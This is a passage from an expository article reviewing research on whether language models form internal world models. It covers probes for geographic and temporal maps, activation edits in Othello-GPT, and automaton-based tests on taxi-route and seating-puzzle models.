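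He then recombined the 32 best patterns so that each covered as small an area as possible, and many of them lined up with individual states. When he did the same for release dates, the patterns lined up with decades. So state membership can be read from the activations, as the objection supposes. But the state patterns are only recombinations of the smooth ones, and the same activations fit both descriptions. Gurnee and Tegmark made a similar conjecture, that the model represents a place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several levels of detail.

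### A map that was already in the text

The second objection is that the statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough map, which is why Li and colleagues want more work on whether the map is learned. For example, Godey and colleagues mention that Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth using only how words co-occur in *The Lord of the Rings*.

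In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Bastien Liétard and colleagues compared language models of the time with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, or list of numbers, based on the words that tend to surround it. Word2Vec often had the lowest error at predicting where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work but thought its models were too small, since the largest had 345 million weights. They did not test Word2Vec on their own datasets.

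Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics should produce a map. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. They assume that, for the names of places,

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × C(distance between i and j),

where C is some function of the distance. In other words, how much more often two names occur together than chance would predict depends only on how far apart the places are. Nevada might appear with Utah much more often than with Vermont, for instance.

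Methods like Word2Vec compress a huge table of these values into short vectors by keeping its strongest patterns. Under the assumption above, these patterns are slow waves across the map. One might be high in the east and low in the west, and another high in the north and low in the south. A linear probe can add several waves together to approximate longitude, just as a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove this for evenly spaced words. For the 48 contiguous states, which are not evenly spaced, they found similar waves in both word vectors and a language model's activations.

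The names don't have to appear together. When researchers deleted every record of two months occurring near each other in Wikipedia, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information, because "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. The same reasoning applies to two towns that no writer has mentioned in the same sentence.

This makes the two hypotheses that Gurnee and Tegmark started from harder to tell apart. They contrasted a mass of correlations with a compact model of the process behind the data, but a table of correlations between place names, once compressed, is a rough map. The theory's proofs, however, cover only word vectors and not full language models, which can also use context, for example to tell the month of May from the verb "may".

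### Running the missing comparison

Barenholtz fitted the same ridge probe to fixed word vectors for the names on two of the six lists, world places and historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. On the full lists, the probe reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the places' coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the figures' year of death.

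Averaging works badly for a name like "Canary Islands", because "Canary" is more closely associated with birds. He therefore also used a method that gives each Wikipedia article a vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. Using these vectors still involves no processing of context, but someone must first work out which place a name refers to. The next table covers the roughly 6,000 test places that have such a vector. For the last column, he subtracted each country's average from the true and the predicted latitudes and correlated what was left. Knowing only each place's country would give 0, and a perfect map would give 1.

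| What the probe was fitted to | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

By R² alone, the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B and come fairly close to Llama-2-7B. For year of death, they match Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy by itself doesn't show whether a model represents the world or only the associations between words, but he does not conclude that language models lack a map.

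His results also include some evidence for a map. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. He also removed from the activations of Llama-2-7B everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country. R² fell to almost zero, as expected when nearly all the variation lies between countries. But a new probe fitted to what remained still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the fixed word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain some geographic information that neither country labels nor these word vectors account for. This information is imprecise, and labels for states and provinces might explain much of it.

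These results help to settle whether the map is learned, meaning that no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. A linear probe on averaged, fixed word vectors is a linear function of the words in the name. It accounts for about half of the variation in coordinates, whereas Llama-2-7B reaches nearly 0.9. On this reading, about half of the result needs no network, and the network contributes most of the rest. It probably does so partly by working out which place the words refer to, since the article vectors already include that information. The language model's wider layers do not explain the difference, because Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 and 0.87 when Barenholtz cut its activations down to 300 numbers per name, the same as the word vectors.

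### A control that would settle more

Comparing a model to fixed vectors shows how much of a result associations can explain, but not whether the rest comes from a map or from richer associations. To tell which, researchers need cases where a map and associations would lead to different answers. Barenholtz proposes using items whose described location differs from the one their names and neighbours would suggest.

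For example, a passage could introduce an invented village 750 kilometres due east of Lisbon and mention only place names associated with Portugal. That location is near Alicante, on Spain's Mediterranean coast. A researcher could fit a probe to ordinary places, then apply it to the model's activations for the village. The probe should output a position near Alicante if the model locates the village on a map, and one near Lisbon if it relies on associations. The researcher would need many such villages, in different directions and at different distances, and would have to run the same test on the average of each passage's word vectors. Success would be strong evidence for a usable map. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have a good map but not work out the position of a new village while processing the passage.

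Barenholtz tested probes on larger areas by removing whole continents from their training data. Every probe then did worse than guessing the average position of the places it was tested on. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This test is very harsh, because a probe that has never been fitted to the Americas must output longitudes that almost no place on the other continents has. It could fail even if the model's own layout were accurate. The problem was milder for historical periods. With a long block of years missing, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, a small but real advantage over the fixed vectors, which all scored below zero.

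### Later studies and newer models

Since 2023, researchers have looked for other kinds of spatial information, often in newer models. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya et al., 2025) studied how Llama-3.2 represents sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This result means little by itself, because each sentence names the relation and the activations only have to preserve that information.

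If the model represents space, "above" and "below" should be opposite directions in the activations, and "above and to the right" should be roughly the sum of "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues found both patterns after reducing the activations to a few dimensions. In the reduced space, the sum was on average 6 degrees away from the direction for the combined relation. In the full activations the angle was 67 degrees, so this geometry accounts for only a small part of what the model represents about these sentences. They also changed the activations to see whether the model's answers would change accordingly. *More than Correlation* (2023) did the same with geographical maps in two older models. Such experiments test whether a model uses a map, which probes can't show.

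In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) returned to real geography with newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They tested direction, distance and borders between local districts in Britain, for instance whether Prescot lies west of Todmorden. Linear classifiers could read these relations from the activations of most of the models, even for a region the classifiers had not been fitted to. The Mistral models did consistently worse. When questioned directly, the models did moderately well on multiple-choice questions but often failed to answer both a yes-or-no question and its opposite correctly, which a person consulting a map could do. Adding the measured distances to the questions did not help. A model can evidently have readable geographical information and still give unreliable answers about geography.

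Researchers can't probe a model's activations when a company keeps them private. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, instead used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a text into a single vector and return it to the user. They took a few early and a few late texts, subtracted one group's vectors from the other's to get a direction for time, and ranked the remaining texts along it. For US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the ranking was roughly chronological.

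With this method, the map is much less likely to come from the probe, because nobody fits thousands of weights to known dates. But the method doesn't answer the objection about word statistics. A speech from 2009 is full of words about a banking crisis, so its vocabulary alone could reveal its date.

Other recent results depend on special training. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tuned models to locate places from descriptions, then applied the ridge probe to them. In most cases the error kept falling until close to the last layer, whereas in Llama-2 the accuracy had levelled off halfway. But a model tuned to state coordinates needs to have them ready just before its output, so this result is weak evidence about what forms from ordinary text. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained a model on local descriptions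 of places and accurately recovered the coordinates of the tenth of the places that were held back, but it used a nonlinear probe, which can do more of the computation itself than a linear one.

### What the map leaves out

Gurnee and Tegmark called their representations "multi-scale" because they found them for the world, the United States and New York City, and for spans of three thousand, seventy and ten years. They fitted a separate probe for each, so good scores for the world and the United States don't show that the model has a single map covering every scale from continent to street. The score of 0.359 for New York suggests that street-level detail was mostly missing in 2023.

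Even a perfect map at every scale would be only a state representation. The location of Los Angeles is a fixed fact attached to a name, so a probe that finds it doesn't show that the model can keep track of anything that moves. Dates are fixed facts too. The activations for Cleopatra and Dante show roughly when each of them died, but not how the world changed between the two deaths. Tehenan and colleagues note the same limitation in their work on cups and tables, which tested where objects are but not how they move.

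The map also does not represent causes or the effects of actions, such as how closing a bridge changes traffic. Places at high latitudes are usually cold, so a second probe could probably read average temperature from the same activations. The two probes would show that latitude and temperature vary together, but not whether the model represents latitude as affecting temperature.

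## Checking that the model uses the map

A probe can read a city's latitude from activations that don't affect the model's output. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) fitted linear probes to a network with random weights, to predict whether each square of a game board held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. The probes were wrong on about 27 per cent of squares, compared with 47 per cent for answering "empty" every time. The network had learned nothing, so it could not have been using the information the probes found. The probes could recover part of the list of moves because the random weights had scrambled it without destroying it.

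Trained networks can carry unused information too. Language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer adds its results to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. Whatever an early layer computes can therefore stay readable in later layers, whether or not it affects the output. The country labels that Gurnee and Tegmark warned about are another case, because a model could use them to choose its words without using the latitude that a probe computes from them.

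Researchers test whether a model uses a represented state by changing that state and watching the output. Suppose a probe of the model's activations indicates that a café is in Lyon. The experimenter stops the computation partway, alters the activations until the probe indicates Paris, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now names the Seine as the nearest river instead of the Rhône, the represented location affects the answer. If it still names the Rhône, either the model doesn't use that location to answer or it has a second copy that the edit missed.

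Some experimenters only damage a representation, for instance by setting a neuron to zero, and check whether the answers get worse. This is weaker evidence than a successful edit, because damage to many other parts of the network would also make its answers worse. An edit from Lyon to Paris has to produce a particular new answer that the experimenter can predict.

### A network trained on Othello

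It is hard to say exactly what a language model should write if Lyon were somewhere else, but in a board game the rules determine what should follow from any change to the board. Li and colleagues chose Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the legal moves depend on the current colours.

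Three of these researchers, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, later published the definition of a world model illustrated above with a robot vacuum cleaner. In 2022 the team trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and learned to predict the next square. The data contained no description of a board, colours or rules.

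On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on test games it had never seen.

They then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the network's activations. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network.

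In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell initially objects that the nonlinear probes might have computed the board themselves from a compressed list of the moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because their labels recorded the colour of each piece rather than whose piece it was. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) fitted linear probes to the same network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent with the colour labels to 99.6 per cent at the best layer.

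The labels matter because the players alternate. A disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so its pattern in the activations keeps switching. A linear probe for "black" has a single set of weights, but it would need one set for odd turns and the opposite set for even turns. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the researcher may have chosen labels that don't match how the network encodes the board.

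Part of this success is trivial. A square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list of moves, so a linear function of the input can identify the empty squares. Under the 2025 definition, knowing which squares are empty therefore doesn't count as learned, but knowing the disc colours does, because they depend on the captures made since each disc was placed. The new result changed Mitchell's mind about the probes. She reports that she and her collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

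### Editing the board

Both teams tested whether the network uses this board. In a typical case, Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game and chose one disc to flip, say from white to black. They adjusted the activations x after the fourth layer in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

L is the probe's loss measured against the edited board, and α is the step size. They then ran the next layer, edited its activations in the same way, and repeated this through the last layer. Editing one layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.

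The researchers then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there were nine legal moves, they took the nine moves to which the network gave the highest probabilities. They counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move in the list took the place of a legal one, so each mistake counted twice.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer, which let them erase discs as well as flip them. The table gives the average number of errors per board, and the last column shows how many there would be if the edit had no effect on the predictions.

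| Edit | Errors after the edit | Errors if the edit had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc in small steps, board reachable in legal play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Flip a disc in small steps, board not reachable in legal play | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 0.02 | 2.73 |

An average of 0.12 errors means about one wrong move in every 17 boards. The unreachable boards are the harder test because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so they cannot have appeared in training. They also partly answer Mitchell's objection to the nonlinear probes. If the later layers based their predictions on a compressed record of a legal game, it is hard to see how they could predict the right moves on a board that no legal game produces.

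In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) repeated the edits with linear directions and also got nearly perfect results. Nanda and colleagues found a less complete effect when they edited the part of the activations that encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Removing this signal for one disc should make the network predict moves as if that disc had not flipped, but it did so only partly. The edited network made 0.49 errors per board, compared with the 1.69 expected if the edit had no effect.

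Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed the representation of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because good players choose moves for strategic reasons.

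### Editing places and dates

There is less evidence that language models use their maps of space and time. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights lined up with their probes. One neuron in Llama-2-7B had activations that correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a work's title and creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would supply the decade. They then held the neuron's activation at a series of fixed values. They tried this with one song, one film and one book, and changing this one neuron was enough to change the predicted decade for each.

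Three works are a small sample, and the neuron appears to affect more than dates. Gurnee and Tegmark also set it to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. Only two were digits of a year, and the others were parts of titles or names.

Zeroing a neuron linked to location had a more obviously geographical effect. In a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the probability of the word "Europe" fell by a factor of about seven. This was the worst case in a large set of articles, so it shows that the neuron can matter but not how much it usually does.

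*More than Correlation* edited the locations represented in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The researchers gave it sentences ending "is located in the country of" and used a probe to push the represented position either towards the true coordinates or away from them. Moving it closer raised next-word accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero. The researchers suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best.

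The large drop is hard to interpret because 80 successive steps away from the truth may push the activations so far from their normal values that they lose other information too. In a related test, random noise did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the direction of the push matters. But noise spread over thousands of activations will mostly miss the directions the model relies on.

A more informative experiment moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires in the model's map. The researchers had trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. After the edit, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the model uses the position. But the changes were too small to alter the classifier's answer.

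One likely reason is that a language model doesn't need coordinates to place Tokyo in Japan. The two names often occur together in text, and editing the coordinates leaves that association intact. Othello-GPT has no comparable shortcut for the colour of a disc that has flipped several times. The edits show that GPT-Neo's represented positions have some influence, but they gave far less control than the edits to Othello-GPT did. As with the probes, results from such old models are weak evidence of how current ones use geography.

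### A board built from many small rules

The Othello edits show that the network uses a board, but not how it computes the board. A person would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this in the same way, because it has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move per layer would take about 60 layers for a 60-move game.

In 2024 a group of student researchers proposed that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics". According to Mitchell, they found neurons that follow very specific rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should count as "yours". These rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict each other, but large numbers of them together almost always give the right board.

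Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of this. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer of the network than the complete, correct board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet edits to the network's internal board still worked in the second half of games, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 if the edits had no effect. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

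The heuristics reading is therefore compatible with the edits. A network can assemble an accurate board from hundreds of crude rules and then use that board to choose its moves. But the reading casts doubt on whether the network has anything more general than a board. Mitchell compares such a collection of rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets reasonably well by adding circles to circles. She expects that rules tied to particular squares could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board, whereas a person who knows the rules of Othello could start playing on one immediately.

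A later attempt to confirm that individual neurons follow such rules failed. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, tested rules for flipping discs, each specifying a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line. Its author matched neurons to these rules and then replaced the activations of all the other neurons in a layer with their averages. If the matched neurons flipped discs by these rules, the network should still have flipped the right discs. In most layers, it did no better than when the author replaced every neuron's activation. It did better in the later layers, but there many neurons matched some rule and so kept their original activations.

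The author calls this only mild evidence against the heuristics reading, because the experiment tested just one kind of rule and may have contained a programming error. As a partial alternative, the thesis suggests that the network copies each disc's colour from earlier positions in the game, giving most weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version matched the output of the network's copying step for 82 per cent of occupied squares. This method would be more general than a list of rules for particular squares, but still approximate.

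Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether only one small network had learned to represent the board. They retrained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. With more than 20 million synthetic games to train on, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With fewer training games, models already trained on ordinary language often did worse than models trained from scratch.

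They gave the same partial games to two models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, instead of probing for the board. The match was fairly close for every pair, with similarities between 0.69 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They consider this stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier studies provided.

Two models would also match closely if both stored a record of the moves or had learned the same local rules, so a close match doesn't show that they share a board. For this comparison, Yuan and Søgaard used versions trained on only 20,000 games, whose top predictions were illegal 15 to 38 per cent of the time. Models that make so many mistakes probably don't have an accurate board for the similarity to depend on. The study makes it more plausible that different networks learn Othello in similar ways, but it involved no edits, so it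 gives no evidence on whether they use a board.

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, which did not reward looking ahead, so it may also be a poor guide to what networks can learn. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They found that it represents the best moves for later turns, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. Leela receives the board as input, so the result doesn't show whether a network can reconstruct one, but it is evidence against the idea that networks trained on games learn only simple heuristics.

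### Whether the test assumes its own answer

Richens and colleagues object that tests of this kind risk circular reasoning. Their objection rests on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In these tests, an experimenter edits a represented state and expects the agent to act well in the altered world. By this result, only an agent with a causal model could do that across a wide enough range of changes.

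The objection has little force against the Othello experiments. The rules of the game determine the legal moves on the edited board independently of the network, and if the network didn't use the representation, editing it would have left about 2.7 errors per board. Li and colleagues reported the starting layer that gave the lowest error, which biases the result slightly towards success, but choosing the best of a few settings could not produce the right moves on 1,000 different boards. The task also didn't require a model of what causes what, because Othello-GPT only had to list the legal moves in a single position, not pursue a goal in a changed environment.

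The objection is stronger where the experimenter has to decide what a sensible response would be. Suppose a network in the harbour town example represents the barometer needle as high, and an experimenter edits this to low. The network now forecasts a storm with a probability of 0.8. This is correct if the needle fell because the air pressure fell, but if someone pushed the needle, the probability should be 0.31. The edit changes only the represented needle, so it doesn't settle which situation applies.

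An experimenter who counts 0.8 as a pass assumes that the edit represents a fall in pressure. The result would show that the network uses the needle's position, but not that it can distinguish a real fall in pressure from a pushed needle. Othello avoids this problem because the legal moves depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, not on how the discs got there.

Even in Othello, passing the test shows only that the represented state affects the output. The researchers edited one position and checked the moves available from it, but they did not play one of those moves and check whether the network then flipped the right discs on the edited board. A network could pass every one of these tests and still represent the board incorrectly a few turns later. Only tests on longer sequences of moves would reveal that failure.

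## Checking that the model tracks how states change

Researchers can test whether a model keeps track of the state over many moves by studying the sequences it produces, without using probes or edits. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and applied them to taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles. Models whose next move was almost always legal often failed these tests.

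### What it means to recover an automaton

The tests apply to any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton is a transition model with a finite list of states, a starting state, a finite list of symbols, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol.

For a taxi in Manhattan, a state is the current intersection together with the destination, and a symbol is a turn such as "north" or "south-west". If no street leads north from an intersection, the symbol "north" takes the taxi to a reject state, which it can never leave. A sequence of turns is valid if it never reaches the reject state.

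Let L_W(q) be the set of valid continuations from state q of the automaton W, and let L_m(s) be the set of continuations that a model m can generate after the sequence s. The model recovers the automaton if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q,

L_m(s) = L_W(q).

The model must allow every legal continuation and no illegal ones, whatever route the taxi took to its current position. Trained networks give every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed only if its probability is above a threshold, usually 1 per cent.

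### Why a legal next move is weak evidence

A model that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every valid sequence has recovered the automaton. But a model can score nearly perfectly on how often its top prediction is legal without being close to recovering it.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A model could give each column a probability of 1/7 regardless of the moves played.

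A column with 1,000 rows can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it is full at only one of those 1,001 heights. The share of boards with no full column is therefore (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent. Every move is legal on these boards, so the model predicts a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards without any information about the discs.

### Testing longer sequences

The Myhill-Nerode theorem suggests a better test. In an automaton without duplicate states, any two states can be distinguished by a sequence that is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long. In a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, a player would have to drop 1,000 discs into the first column to distinguish an empty grid from one with a single disc in that column.

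The *distinction* test measures whether a model separates different states. Take two states, and a sequence of moves leading to each. Let D_W be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. The boundary, B_W, contains the members of D_W that stay legal from both states until their last move. D_m and B_m are the corresponding sets for the continuations that the model allows after each sequence. Then

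recall = |B_W ∩ D_m| / |B_W|

precision = |B_m ∩ D_W| / |B_m|.

Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's own boundary that reflects a real difference.

Suppose a grid has two columns, A and B, with room for two discs each. The opening "B" leaves two spaces in A and one in B, while the opening "AB" leaves one space in each. The true boundary is AA, ABA and BAA, because each sequence is legal after "B" but overfills column A after "AB".

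Suppose a model makes no mistakes on the first board but two on the second, where it allows ABA and refuses B as the next move. It correctly refuses AA and BAA on the second board, so its recall is 2/3. The model's own boundary is AA and B. Only AA reflects a real difference, so its precision is 1/2.

The *compression* test measures whether a model treats sequences that lead to the same state alike. The openings "AB" and "BA" lead to the same board, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. There is no true boundary between them, so any difference the model makes is an error. The researchers generated 30 continuations after one sequence and checked whether every token in them also passed the threshold when the continuation followed the other sequence. If any token failed, the pair scored 0.

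A model needs to pass both tests. The uniform guesser passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all sequences alike, but its distinction recall is 0.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built a street graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then trained networks from scratch on three sets of routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns:

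- The first set contained 2.9 million shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- The second contained 31 million shortest paths computed after adding random delays to the streets, to imitate traffic.
- The third contained 91 million random walks, in which each turn was a random choice among the available streets.

The network for the first set had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96 to 99 per cent of the routes the networks generated were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

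| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks have excellent scores in the first two columns. The scores in the other columns show that the two shortest-path networks neither separate different states reliably nor treat different routes to the same state alike. The random-walk network separates states almost perfectly but fails half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers looked only one turn ahead.

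These scores depend on the threshold for counting a turn as allowed. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1 per cent to one in a million, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because nearly every turn now counted as allowed. At a threshold of one in ten thousand, the network did fairly well on both tests, with 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall. The two shortest-path networks did badly on distinction at every threshold the researchers tried.

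They also drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes imply. An algorithm started with the real intersections and added real streets as long as a route followed them. When a route took an impossible turn, the algorithm added a false street, up to half a mile long, choosing the one that made the most of the following turns possible. The resulting map has streets labelled "north-west" that run east, and others that would need flyovers. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes at all.

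As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so isolated random errors do not explain the network's map.

### Forcing the taxi off its route

The detour experiment is a more practical test of the same networks. While a network generated a route, the researchers overrode each turn with a fixed probability. They substituted either a random legal turn or the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

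| Substituted turn | Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Shortest paths with delays | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Least likely | Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Least likely | Shortest paths with delays | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Least likely | Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

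In this Manhattan experiment, the researchers overrode turns and left the streets open, although Quanta Magazine described it as blocking 1 per cent of the streets. When they overrode 1 per cent of turns, about two thirds of the shortest-path network's routes were still valid. The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so only about a third of them would include any detour at this rate. Valid routes fell by nearly as much, which suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

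### Why the training data made the difference

A shortest path never includes a turn that takes the taxi out of its way, so a network trained only on such paths has no examples of how to continue after one. It also can't learn to distinguish an impossible turn from an inefficient one, since neither appears in the data. Random walks include inefficient turns everywhere, so they cover far more of the streets and of what follows each turn.

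The random-walk network also had more data and more weights than the shortest-path network, but that can't be the whole explanation. The network trained on paths with delays also had 1.5 billion weights, and it trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-path network, yet it did no better.

This also complicates the distinction scores. The definition of recovery requires a network to give every legal turn a probability above the threshold, including inefficient turns. A network that had a perfect map but had learned to suggest only efficient turns would therefore have low recall. The detour results are less open to this objection, because in those tests the network only had to choose a legal turn from wherever it was.

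### Othello games and seating puzzles

Training data had the same effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from the original Othello experiments, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. The random-game network scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, 97 per cent of the random-game network's games remained valid, compared with 5 per cent of the championship network's. The random-game results agree with the earlier successful edits to that network's internal board, and extend the evidence from single moves to whole games.

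For general language models, the researchers used puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the clues so far. For the compression test, they gave a model two sets of clues that allow the same arrangements and checked whether it judged further statements the same way after both.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. No model scored above 0.57 on distinction recall. The paper's text says no model scored above 0.40 on compression, but its table lists 0.53 for the largest Qwen 1.5 model.

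This test is strict, because the researchers tried five further statements and counted any disagreement as a failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 37 per cent of the time. A low score is therefore evidence that a model's answers are unreliable, but not necessarily that its picture of the seats is incoherent. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

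### A good map that the model loses its place on

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network, two years after Vafa and colleagues concluded from their results that the taxi networks had incoherent maps. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection next to its destination. In a sample of 200 cases, the network then chose the right turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they used random intersections.

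They also ran the check missing from the Othello edits. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, entered a turn, and looked at which intersection's pattern grew the most. The correct next intersection's pattern grew the most for 76.6 per cent of the streets they tested, and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network therefore represents much of how each turn changes the taxi's position, as well as the position itself.

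Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the way the network stores its map. The network has patterns for more than 4,500 intersections but only 1,600 activations per token, so the patterns overlap. Usually the pattern for the true position is strong enough to dominate. On unusual rides it weakens, and the network may act as if the taxi were at another intersection, where different turns may be legal. Many of these errors still lead to legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

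The tests produce many such rides. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, but the pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. Errors are especially common in rides that have lasted at least 60 moves and are still at least 20 moves from the destination. These rides account for 0.1 per cent of positions in training but 5.4 per cent in the test.

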